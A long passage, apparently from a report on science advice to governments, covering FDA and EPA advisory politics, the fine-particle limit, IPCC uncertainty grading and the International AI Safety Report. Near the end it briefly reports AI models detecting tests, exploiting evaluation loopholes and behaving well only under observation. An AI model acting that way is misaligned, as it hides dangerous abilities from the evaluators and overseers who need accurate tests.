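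Other policies have depended just as much on the person in charge. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* describes how Diamantas retreated from positions Makary had announced in medical journals. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency also appears to have paused publication of its rejection letters. Those letters let outsiders compare the FDA's reasons with the company's account of them, so the pause is a loss regardless of the vouchers' merits. In October the FDA released a new framework for rare-disease drugs. An analyst quoted by Jensen (2026), in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, thought it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

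In mid-November the White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for FDA commissioner after support among Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Analysts cited in Gardner's *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (2026) did not expect the withdrawal to disrupt the agency. The next nominee will probably face a Congress controlled by Democrats, who can ask for commitments on vouchers and rejection letters before voting.

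## Science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency

The FDA's voucher scheme depended on one commissioner, but Congress gave the head of the EPA, the Administrator, less discretion over air pollution. The Clean Air Act sets the test that a national pollution limit must meet and requires the EPA to gather the science and show it to outside experts. The Administrator must give reasons for departing from their advice. These rules have so far kept a limit on fine particles in force against the wishes of the current Administrator, Lee Zeldin. They did not protect the outside advisers' jobs or the office whose scientists assembled the evidence.

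### From evidence to a limit

Under the Act, each limit must be "requisite" to protect people's health and must leave "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency may not consider costs when setting these limits. States can consider costs afterwards, when they decide which factories, power plants and vehicles must pollute less.

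Congress has therefore settled part of the cost ratio *R*. Leaving money out of the cost of a false alarm makes *R* larger, but the Act doesn't set its value. Scientists have found no concentration of fine particles below which harm stops, so a limit that ignored money and allowed no harm would have to be zero. The Supreme Court avoided that result by reading "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary. The Administrator must still decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence of harm must be.

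The EPA must thoroughly review its national air-quality limits every five years. Agency scientists first write an Integrated Science Assessment, which reviews the research and grades how well it supports each suspected health effect. Other staff then write a policy assessment, which uses the evidence to set out a range of possible limits. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, seven outside experts whom the Administrator appoints, reviews the drafts in public and recommends whether to change the limit. The Administrator publishes a proposal, takes comments and decides. If the decision differs from the committee's advice "in any important respect", he must explain why, according to *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these limits.

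The committee's job includes both assessment and management, which the Red Book separates. Estimating how many people die early at a given concentration is assessment, but recommending a lower limit because the margin of safety is too small also requires a view about acceptable risk.

### The panel that met without the EPA

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are at most 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Their sources include power plants, vehicle exhausts and fires. In 2012 the EPA set the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air.

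The committee's seven members can't cover epidemiology, toxicology and atmospheric chemistry in depth, so for decades the EPA had added a panel of specialists for each pollutant. In October 2018 the acting Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the panel on particle pollution in the middle of its review. He wanted a decision by the end of 2020. Earlier reviews had often overrun the five-year deadline, so speed was a reasonable aim. In April 2019 the committee asked him to bring the panel back or appoint one with similar expertise, but he gave it a pool of consultants instead.

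Twenty of the dismissed specialists met anyway in October 2019, near Washington. Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer, chaired the meeting, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter pollution rules, hosted it. The specialists followed the EPA's usual procedure, with open sessions and public comments, and recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10.

The advisers' host gave critics a reason to doubt their neutrality, but the EPA had originally chosen the advisers for their expertise. Their main disadvantage was that Wheeler had no special legal duty to explain why he departed from their report. The EPA only had to consider it as a public comment.

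### Tony Cox and the argument about causation

The official committee's chair was Louis Anthony (Tony) Cox Jr., a statistician and risk consultant whose past work the oil industry had partly funded. He argued that the EPA's studies showed an association between particles and deaths without showing that cutting particles would prevent deaths. He also thought the agency's method of grading evidence relied too much on expert judgement that nobody could test.

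The first objection deserves a serious answer, because air pollution's effect on any one person is small and another cause could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose smokers die at twice the rate of non-smokers, and 23% of people smoke in a polluted city but only 15% in a clean one. The polluted city's death rate will be about 7% higher (1.23 divided by 1.15) even if its air harms nobody. Large studies find an effect of about that size for a 10-microgram difference in pollution.

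Cox could also cite a famous result that had shrunk. Dublin banned the sale of coal in 1990, and a 2002 study reported that deaths from heart and respiratory disease then fell sharply. In 2013 some of the same researchers compared Dublin with places that had no ban. They found that heart deaths had been falling there too, and only the fall in respiratory deaths still looked like an effect of the ban.

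Epidemiologists replied that some studies record whether each participant smokes. In the Six Cities study of 1993, the death rate was 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest after adjusting for smoking. They also cited laboratory experiments on animals and human volunteers that show how particles could damage the heart and lungs. In 2020 Xiao Wu, Francesca Dominici and colleagues analysed records of 68.5 million older Americans with five statistical methods, three of them designed for causal questions. All five suggested that a reduction of 10 micrograms lowers the death rate by 6% to 7%. On those estimates, a cut from the old limit of 12 to 9 would lower the death rate by about 2%.

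These methods can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured, so they do not fully resolve Cox's objection. But a hidden cause would have to track pollution closely across many populations and study designs, which becomes less plausible as the studies accumulate. Nobody can ethically assign people to breathe dirty air for 20 years, so a regulator who insisted on that kind of experiment would never act. Cox's caution suits a scientist who wants to avoid publishing a false claim better than it suits a law that requires a margin of safety, because under that requirement the Administrator must act before the evidence is complete.

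### From 12 to 9

Cox's committee could not agree on the annual limit. Some members thought the link with deaths was too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to studies that found harm below 12. In December 2020, Wheeler kept the limit at 12. Because the committee had split, he could side with some of its members, so the duty to explain a departure from its advice did little to constrain him.

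President Biden ordered a review of the decision soon after taking office. In 2021 his EPA Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the clean-air committee and of the agency's broader Science Advisory Board, according to the American Thoracic Society's *EPA Dismisses Trump Appointed Members* (2021). The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* called the dismissals unusual and noted that two of the dismissed members returned to the new clean-air committee.

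The new committee unanimously found that 12 was too high. A majority favoured 8 to 10, and a minority 10 to 11. The majority's range matched that of the self-convened panel, but the two groups were not fully independent. Lianne Sheppard, who chaired the new committee, had sat on the panel, and Frey had since joined the EPA, where he later ran its research office. Better evidence that the science had changed is that one of the two members who served on both committees had supported 12 the first time and changed his mind after seeing the newer studies.

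In 2024 Regan cut the limit to 9. He had more research than Wheeler did, and he also read the studies differently. Each study is most informative near the average concentration its subjects breathed, because most of its data lie there. Wheeler took the mean of those averages across a group of American studies, which was 13.5, and kept the limit at 12 because it was already lower. Regan used the lowest average at which a key American study had found harm, 9.3, and set the limit just below it.

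Both procedures make sense, but they guard against different mistakes. Averaging the studies prevents one unreliable result from lowering the limit, but risks a false clearance if the study with the cleanest air is right. Regan's method accepts more false alarms to avoid that. The choice depends on *R*, and both Administrators had to defend their choices in print.

Industry groups argued that Regan's own reasoning led to a limit of 10. The limit applies at the dirtiest monitor in an area, and most residents breathe cleaner air. EPA analysis suggested that a limit 15% to 18% above 9.3, or 10.7 to 11.0, would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. Regan replied that people who live near the dirtiest monitors deserve protection too. The D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld his decision and called this concern permissible, but said the evidence could also support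 limits other than 9.

### The agency against its own limit

EPA scientists had estimated that the new soot limit would save 4,500 lives a year, according to *Court Orders the EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, a statement by NRDC, an environmental group that sued the agency. Industry groups and two dozen states asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the limit. The EPA defended it when the judges heard the case in December 2024, but the presidency changed hands before they ruled.

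Zeldin's EPA first asked the court to wait and said it would write a replacement. In November 2025 it instead asked the judges to cancel the limit. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees this as a way to avoid formal rulemaking, which would have required the agency to publish a proposal and answer comments. The agency would also have had to explain why the limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter was wrong after spending years defending it. At that point the advisory committee had no members to consult.

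The EPA now argued that Regan had needed to carry out a "thorough review" of all the science before changing the limit, and that he should have considered costs. The judges rejected both arguments in June 2026. They held that the Act requires a thorough review every five years but lets the Administrator revise a limit sooner based on the most relevant new studies. They also found nothing in the record to support the states' claim that Regan's real aim was to promote environmental justice or fight climate change. The decision was unanimous, and Ronald Reagan had appointed the judge who wrote it.

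A limit has little effect until the EPA identifies the areas that exceed it, because only then must states plan to clean up the air there. The agency missed its deadline for identifying them, and on 17 July a federal judge in California ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*. Guillén (2026), in *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations*, writes that the administration stalled. Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reports that the EPA began the process in October while stating that the standard should not take effect.

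The limit may not last. In August industry groups asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing again that the EPA should have reviewed the science thoroughly and considered costs (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The petitions were unresolved in mid-November. The EPA could also use the ruling to loosen the limit itself. Bracewell (2026), a law firm, points out that the agency can now revisit a limit early with a lighter review. Zeldin would still have to publish his reasons and defend them against the record from 2024.

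### New advisers and no research office

On 28 January 2025, the day before the Senate confirmed Zeldin, the EPA dismissed the members of the clean-air committee and the Science Advisory Board. The acting Administrator, James Payne, called it a decision to "reset" the two bodies, according to The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*. Some members had two or three years left in their terms, according to Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* Federal law requires both bodies to exist.

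Regan's purge had made this one easier to defend, because the new administration could say it was doing what its predecessor had done. But Regan filled the clean-air committee within months, while Zeldin left it empty until March 2026. He then appointed seven people, including a retina surgeon and Cox, who returned as chair (NAM's *EPA Appoints New CASAC*). According to Reilly and Guillén's *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (2026), his choices included industry representatives but none of the academic researchers who usually make up most of the committee.

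A committee without academic researchers is poorly equipped to judge a dispute about academic epidemiology, even though industry scientists can know a great deal about emissions and an advisory committee benefits from a sceptic like Cox. The new Science Advisory Board, which Zeldin named in April, is larger, with a chair and 36 members. E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* reported that two of them work for the chemical company Chemours. Zeldin promised that the board would give "rigorous, independent, evidence-based, scientific advice".

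Advisers elsewhere in the government also lost their posts. Goldman (2026), in *Attacks on Independent Science and How We're Fighting Back*, counts 194 federal advisory committees that the administration ended in 2025, compared with 23 that closed in 2024. Of the 194, 151 belonged to science agencies. Goldman runs the Union of Concerned Scientists, so she is a party to the dispute, and a count of committees does not show how many did useful work. Borst (2026), in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*, reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists and another non-profit began reassembling former EPA advisers on clean air and children's health in July 2026.

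The loss of the EPA's own scientists may matter more, since outside advisers can only review assessments that others have written. The Office of Research and Development had about 1,500 staff at the start of 2025, and its scientists wrote the assessments behind the air-quality limits. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close the office and cut staff. Some of the office's scientists moved to the offices that write regulations, and others to a new unit in the Administrator's office, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. The agency said the change would bring research closer to its legal duties and to the rules it was writing.

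This defence has some merit. Research that arrives after a rule is finished is too late to inform it, and scientists who work beside rule-writers may produce more useful studies. The same argument supports bringing CAISI closer to the White House. But the head of the EPA's old research office was a separate official who could tell the Administrator that the evidence didn't support a plan. Scientists in the Administrator's own office answer more directly to the official whose plans they assess.

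An EPA official acknowledged in testimony in June 2026 that administration priorities sway the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). Elected governments are entitled to choose which problems their scientists study, and the admission does not show that anyone altered a result. But an Administrator can avoid unwelcome findings about a pollutant by never commissioning a study of it.

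### Five authors and the endangerment finding

In 2009 the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for the agency's limits on emissions from cars and trucks. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, chose five people to reassess the science, including the physicist Steven Koonin and the climatologist Judith Curry. All five had publicly criticised mainstream climate science. They wrote a draft in about two months, without public meetings.

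In their report, they accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive efforts to cut emissions could do more harm than good. The Energy Department published the report on 29 July 2025, the same day the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, citing the report in support.

Wright said he had exerted no control over the authors' conclusions, and he invited public comments. He may not have needed to control them, because he already knew roughly what the five thought. Some of their points were fair, for example that researchers had relied too often on an extreme scenario of future emissions. But more than 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the five of cherry-picking evidence and misrepresenting studies.

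The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, started and paid for their own review without being asked. In September 2025 their committee reported that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that even stronger evidence now supported it. It called the evidence of harm from human-caused greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute". The Academies also chose their authors, but from a much wider range of specialists, and sent the draft to outside reviewers before publication.

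Two advocacy groups sued over how the Energy Department produced its report. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups that advise the government to have balanced membership, hold open meetings and make their papers available. Wright disbanded the five-author group in September 2025, while the case was under way. On 30 January 2026, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the department had broken the law.

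The EPA still repealed the endangerment finding two weeks after the ruling. The agency said it was not relying on the Energy Department's report, citing concerns that commenters had raised. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act had never authorised it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. This switch to a legal argument made the quality of the science much less relevant, because if the EPA's reading of the Act is correct, the repeal can stand even if the National Academies are entirely right. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit within days.

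### What the law could protect

The particle limit survived because Regan had left a record of which studies he relied on, what his advisers recommended and why he disagreed with Wheeler. The judges could read that record, and the EPA's lawyers could not remove it when the agency changed sides. Environmental groups and other states had also joined the case, and they still defended the limit in court after the agency abandoned it.

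The same rules would protect a weaker limit if an Administrator argued for it competently, because judges defer to the EPA on scientific questions and mainly check whether it considered the evidence and explained its decision. A later Administrator can reverse a decision under the same conditions, as Regan did, so a mistake need not be permanent.

Advisers have much weaker protection, although courts have sometimes enforced rules about who may serve. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, Wheeler's predecessor, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees but let people who worked for regulated companies stay. In 2020 two federal courts ruled against the ban because the agency had not properly explained it. By then Cox's committee had already given its advice on particles. The Clean Air Act requires the committee to have seven members, including a physician and someone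 from a state air agency, but it doesn't stop a new Administrator from replacing all seven at once.

The committee's influence gives administrations a reason to seek control of its seats. In *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, published on Mondaq, a lawyer wrote that he had come to regard agreement with the committee as "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a rule to survive in court. He suspected that this was why its membership had become a political fight, and wondered whether judges would keep deferring to a body that each administration rebuilds. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would slow this rebuilding. Congress would also have to set a deadline for filling empty seats, or an Administrator could let terms expire and leave the seats vacant.

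## How the UN climate panel states uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to grade how sure they are of each main finding, which few other official assessors do. Politicians can influence the IPCC's work more openly than they can at the EPA, where a new head can change the advice the agency receives by replacing the advisers. Governments edit the summary of each IPCC report line by line, under published rules and with the scientists in the room.

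The IPCC, founded in 1988, is a body of member governments that does no research of its own. Every five to eight years, hundreds of unpaid scientists assess the published literature in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions (mitigation). The latest completed assessment, the sixth, ended in 2023.

### Confidence and likelihood

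Before 2010, the three groups described uncertainty differently. The physical-science group mostly gave likelihoods, while the impacts group combined likelihood with confidence, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010). The mitigation group described the evidence in words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three groups the same two scales.

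*Confidence* expresses how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They have no formula for this choice, so two teams could assign different levels to the same evidence, but more evidence and more agreement should both raise confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level.

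*Likelihood* expresses a probability, which authors may get from statistics, models or expert judgement:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so "likely" correctly describes an outcome with a probability of 70% or 97%. Under the guidance, authors should therefore give a narrower numerical range when they can. They also may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

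Two people can give the same likelihood with very different confidence. Suppose one is tossing a coin she has tested a thousand times, and the other is betting on a race between two horses he has never seen. Both might say 50%, but the bettor should expect to change his number as soon as he learns something about the horses. The AI Security Institute's November letter used "highly uncertain" to describe a level of confidence.

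Because groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. Authors must also include a "traceable account" in the chapter, describing how they got from the evidence to the grade. Anyone who doubts the grade can then look for the step that went wrong.

### Grading climate sensitivity

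One of the main findings of the sixth assessment was about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The 2021 physical-science report gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

The panel had four lines of evidence: physical understanding of processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds; the warming that instruments have measured; evidence of ancient climates; and comparisons of climate models with observations to see which models are realistic. These lines rely on largely different data, so a mistake in one would probably not appear in the rest. They also agreed well. Robust evidence and high agreement justify high confidence, which allowed the panel to state a likelihood.

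"Very likely" means that the true value has at least a 90% chance of lying between 2 and 5°C. The panel graded the two ends of the range separately. It had high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end, because it could not rule out values above 5°C. A single grade for the whole range would have hidden the weaker evidence at the upper end, where the danger was greatest.

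A reader can use these grades in a decision. If the remaining 10% is split evenly, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is 5%. Someone who thinks that preparing too little for such warming is 30 times as bad as preparing too much should prepare if the chance is above 1/31, or about 3%. At 5%, she should prepare. But medium confidence means that the 5% is itself uncertain. If the true figure were 2%, she should not prepare, so she has a reason to fund more research on the upper end.

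In the IPCC's fifth assessment, the first to use the 2010 guidance, author teams still related confidence to likelihood in different ways and often did not explain how. Experiments have also shown that many readers misunderstand the terms in the scales.

### Line-by-line approval

Each working group's report runs to well over a thousand pages, and most policymakers read only its *Summary for Policymakers*, usually about 30 to 40 pages. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), governments *approve* the summary by discussing and agreeing on every line, but they only *accept* the chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced as a whole. The authors remain responsible for what the chapters say.

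Because decisions need consensus, a single government can delay a sentence for hours. Delegates can shorten, soften, qualify or delete it, but they can't make the summary contradict the chapters. The lead authors are there to tell them when a proposal would do that.

The chapters sometimes change afterwards to match the summary. Apart from small editorial changes, the IPCC (2024) allows only those needed for consistency, and authors must list them in writing. The changes can be minor. The IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2022) includes one to a footnote in the mitigation report, which replaced "Energy and Industry-CO2" with "Fossil-Fuel and Industry" and corrected 2010 to 2008.

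The consistency rule is good at keeping false statements out of the summary, but it doesn't stop delegates from deleting accurate ones, because what remains is still consistent with the chapters.

This happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary of a mitigation report. The draft included graphs of emission trends for different groups of countries. According to Dialogue Earth, developing countries objected that the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden of cutting emissions. Governments removed the graphs from the summary but left them in the full report. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, compared the approved text with a leaked draft and found that governments had deleted or modified several other paragraphs and figures. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead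 the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject by removing whatever made any one government uncomfortable.

Rich countries also object to wording that doesn't suit them. In 2022 the United States and Germany opposed the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries", which carry obligations under the UN climate treaty (Bose (2022), in *IPCC*). EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the 2023 summary of the whole sixth assessment. EcoWatch relied on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which was the only outlet allowed to watch and is the main way outsiders know about these edits.

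But determined opposition doesn't always succeed. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil resisted the idea of a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* recounts that the scientists writing the chapter had heard the idea was controversial and prepared the chapter expecting objections. The carbon budget was the last part of the summary to win approval, and it became one of the most influential ideas in climate policy.

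Governments that have approved every line of the summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. This helps in climate negotiations, where almost 200 countries have to start from the same facts. Line-by-line approval also makes the summary weakest on the questions that divide governments most, such as which countries' emissions are growing and what kinds of agreement work. I think this trade-off is reasonable for the IPCC, because anyone who wants the deleted graphs can find them in the chapters. But few people look, since the summary is the most widely read and influential part of an IPCC report (Hughes, 2024, *The Politics of Approval*).

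Once a report is final, the IPCC also publishes its review drafts, the comments on them and the authors' replies. The EPA's 2001 drafts, by contrast, became public only through an investigation.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's best-known mistake was in a part of a report that governments had not reviewed line by line. In 2007 the impacts group's chapter on Asia said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about a glaciologist's prediction. The 2035 date was physically implausible, because a glacier 200 metres thick that thins by a metre a year would last about 200 years.

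Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors kept it. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, almost three years after the report came out. The "very high" likelihood rating had made the error worse, because it suggested that someone had weighed the evidence for the date.

The correction came two months after hackers published emails between climate scientists. Critics read the emails as attempts to suppress dissent. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how the two episodes deepened sceptics' distrust of the IPCC. In March 2010 the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national academies of science, to review the panel's procedures.

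In its report that August, the council judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that the editors who oversaw reviews had too little authority to make authors deal with criticism. It also found that the impacts group had expressed high confidence in some claims with little evidence behind them, such as that crop yields in parts of Africa could halve by 2020. Some other claims were too vague for anyone to prove wrong, which made it easy to assign them high confidence.

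The common scales of 2010 were partly a response to this criticism. The IPCC also tightened its rules on sources outside scientific journals, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, created an executive committee and set up a procedure for investigating and correcting errors. The IPCC (2011) made further changes to its review and approval procedures in Kampala. With such an error procedure, the IPCC could probably have corrected the glacier claim much sooner. The procedure would not have prevented the claim, because that was the job of the reviewers, and the authors ignored them.

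### Sea level and the missing ice

The 2007 assessment also gave many readers too reassuring an impression of sea-level rise. Its physical-science volume projected that seas would rise 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. The range left out future rapid changes in how the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica flow into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers there speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this, so the panel had no sound way to project it.

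They disclosed the omission, writing that they understood these effects too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound, and that the top of the range could rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in step with temperature. But 59 centimetres was easier to put in a headline or a planning document than a caveat about missing ice. The previous assessment had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, so a reader who compared only the upper figures would have thought the danger had shrunk.

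In *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* in 2007, Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues criticised the panel's reliance on consensus. They argued that when a large group looks for statements everyone can accept, it emphasises the expected outcome. The numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds, and possibilities that nobody can quantify are overlooked. They thought consensus had been useful while governments still doubted that people were warming the planet, but that governments now needed a fuller account of the uncertainty, including where experts disagreed and what the models left out.

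In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, offered an explanation in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and critics punish them more for exaggerating a warning than for understating one. Scientists therefore tend to demand stronger evidence for dramatic claims. They behave as if the cost ratio *R* were low, perhaps without noticing that they have chosen a value.

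The evidence for a general bias is mixed. Brysse and colleagues relied mostly on cases in which scientists had been too cautious, but the glacier claim exaggerated the danger, and past projections of global temperature have held up well. The panel also had a good reason in 2007 not to invent a figure for the missing ice. The criticism is strongest when applied to how the panel presented its range. Anyone who publishes a range that excludes a known danger should say so wherever the range appears, or people will read its upper end as the worst case.

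Mastrandrea and colleagues had moved in this direction in 2010. They encouraged authors to describe the tails of a distribution, the improbable outcomes at either end. They also warned, much as Heather Douglas had, that authors can frame a finding to avoid either false positives or false negatives.

The 2021 report followed this advice. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, but it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres because of "deep uncertainty" about ice sheets. It called such outcomes low-likelihood, high-impact, and described some of them as storylines, which are plausible chains of events without a precise probability.

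The panel had low confidence in the two-metre figure, which means that the evidence for it is thin, not that it is improbable. A council replacing a beach path can plan for the likely range and rebuild the path later if necessary. The designers of a coastal nuclear power station have a much higher *R* and should also consider the two metres. An AI evaluator could use the same method for dangers it can describe but not yet measure, such as a model that behaves well only because it has detected signs of a test.

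### Policy-relevant but not prescriptive

The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and its authors often make conditional statements. In a 2018 special report, they found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. This resembles a threshold determination, since governments had chosen 1.5°C as a goal in the Paris Agreement and the scientists reported what meeting it would take.

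Lidskog and Sundqvist's *Political Context* notes that scholars have questioned whether the IPCC can keep science and policy so far apart. The IPCC's choices do influence policy. If most of the scenarios it assesses rely on machines or forests that remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example, governments may conclude that they can cut emissions more slowly. The Red Book made a similar point about chemicals, and its remedy of stating such assumptions openly applies here too.

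But the rule has practical advantages. A government that dislikes carbon taxes can still accept the IPCC's estimate of what they would achieve, because accepting the estimate does not commit it to adopting them.

### An American withdrawal and a disputed timetable

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and 65 other international bodies on 7 January 2026, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The country had already stopped taking part. In March 2025 it missed an IPCC plenary session for the first time since 1988, and NASA ended its contract to support the mitigation group. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), the United States had provided roughly $67 million, about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, but paid nothing in 2025.

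American scientists are still working on IPCC reports without their government. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors from US institutions on the next three reports, and universities and charities have helped to pay for their travel. As things stand, the US government will have no say in the wording of those reports, and the IPCC will lose the advantage of having American officials agree to it.

A dispute over timing has done more to disrupt the upcoming seventh assessment. The countries in the Paris Agreement are due to finish the second global stocktake, a review of their collective progress, in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three working-group reports out by then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part, according to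 Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

Their argument has some force. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline would leave them less than three years. Delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, with the mitigation report due between September 2028 and July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest timetable would deliver that report too late for that phase, though before ministers met. But some of the countries asking for more time also sell a lot of oil and gas, and a report that came after the ministers' meeting would spare them an awkward text there.

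In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa, failed for the sixth time to agree, and left without a budget. Carbon Brief reported that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the meeting a "profound disappointment". Varadhan (2026) warned in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that countries might have to plan their next steps without a consensus on questions such as how far some warming is reversible.

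On 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). Skea had said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so the delay may have given those who wanted a slower timetable what they sought. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

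Governments cannot rewrite the chapters, but they decide when the chapters are published and whether to fund them. Protecting the text from politicians does little good if they can keep it from being published in time.

### The International AI Safety Report

People often compare the *International AI Safety Report* to the IPCC's work. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The second full edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and the AI Security Institute provided the secretariat.

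Like IPCC authors, the writers assess published research and make no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, whose members commented on drafts. But the writers had full discretion over the content, and governments did not approve the report line by line.

This lets the writers be quicker and blunter than the IPCC, and they published updates between the two editions. It also leaves governments less committed to the result. *Time* magazine reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. An administration that disliked the text could withhold its support, whereas in the IPCC's process it would have had to argue over the wording and then accept the outcome.

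The report uses ordinary words such as "could" and "some evidence" instead of two scales like the IPCC's. It also lists gaps in the evidence and describes where experts disagree. For example, the writers report that experts differ widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Reporting this disagreement is more honest than giving a compromise figure, and it is close to what Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted from the IPCC. But "could" is as vague here as in the AI Security Institute's letter, and readers cannot compare the strength of the evidence for different risks.

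Formal grades would be hard to assign in such a young field, where much of the evidence comes from the companies that make the models. Many findings would rest on limited evidence and low agreement, and the IPCC's guidance does not allow a confidence level for such findings. Labelling them as "limited evidence, low agreement" would still help a minister see which warnings come from repeated measurements and which from plausible reasoning.

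A government could not use the report to decide whether to allow the release of a particular model. The report appears about once a year, while developers release new models every few months. It also covers general-purpose AI as a whole and sets no thresholds. It is much more useful for judging what a test can prove. The 2026 report found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

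### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February (Minkara (2026)). The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)).

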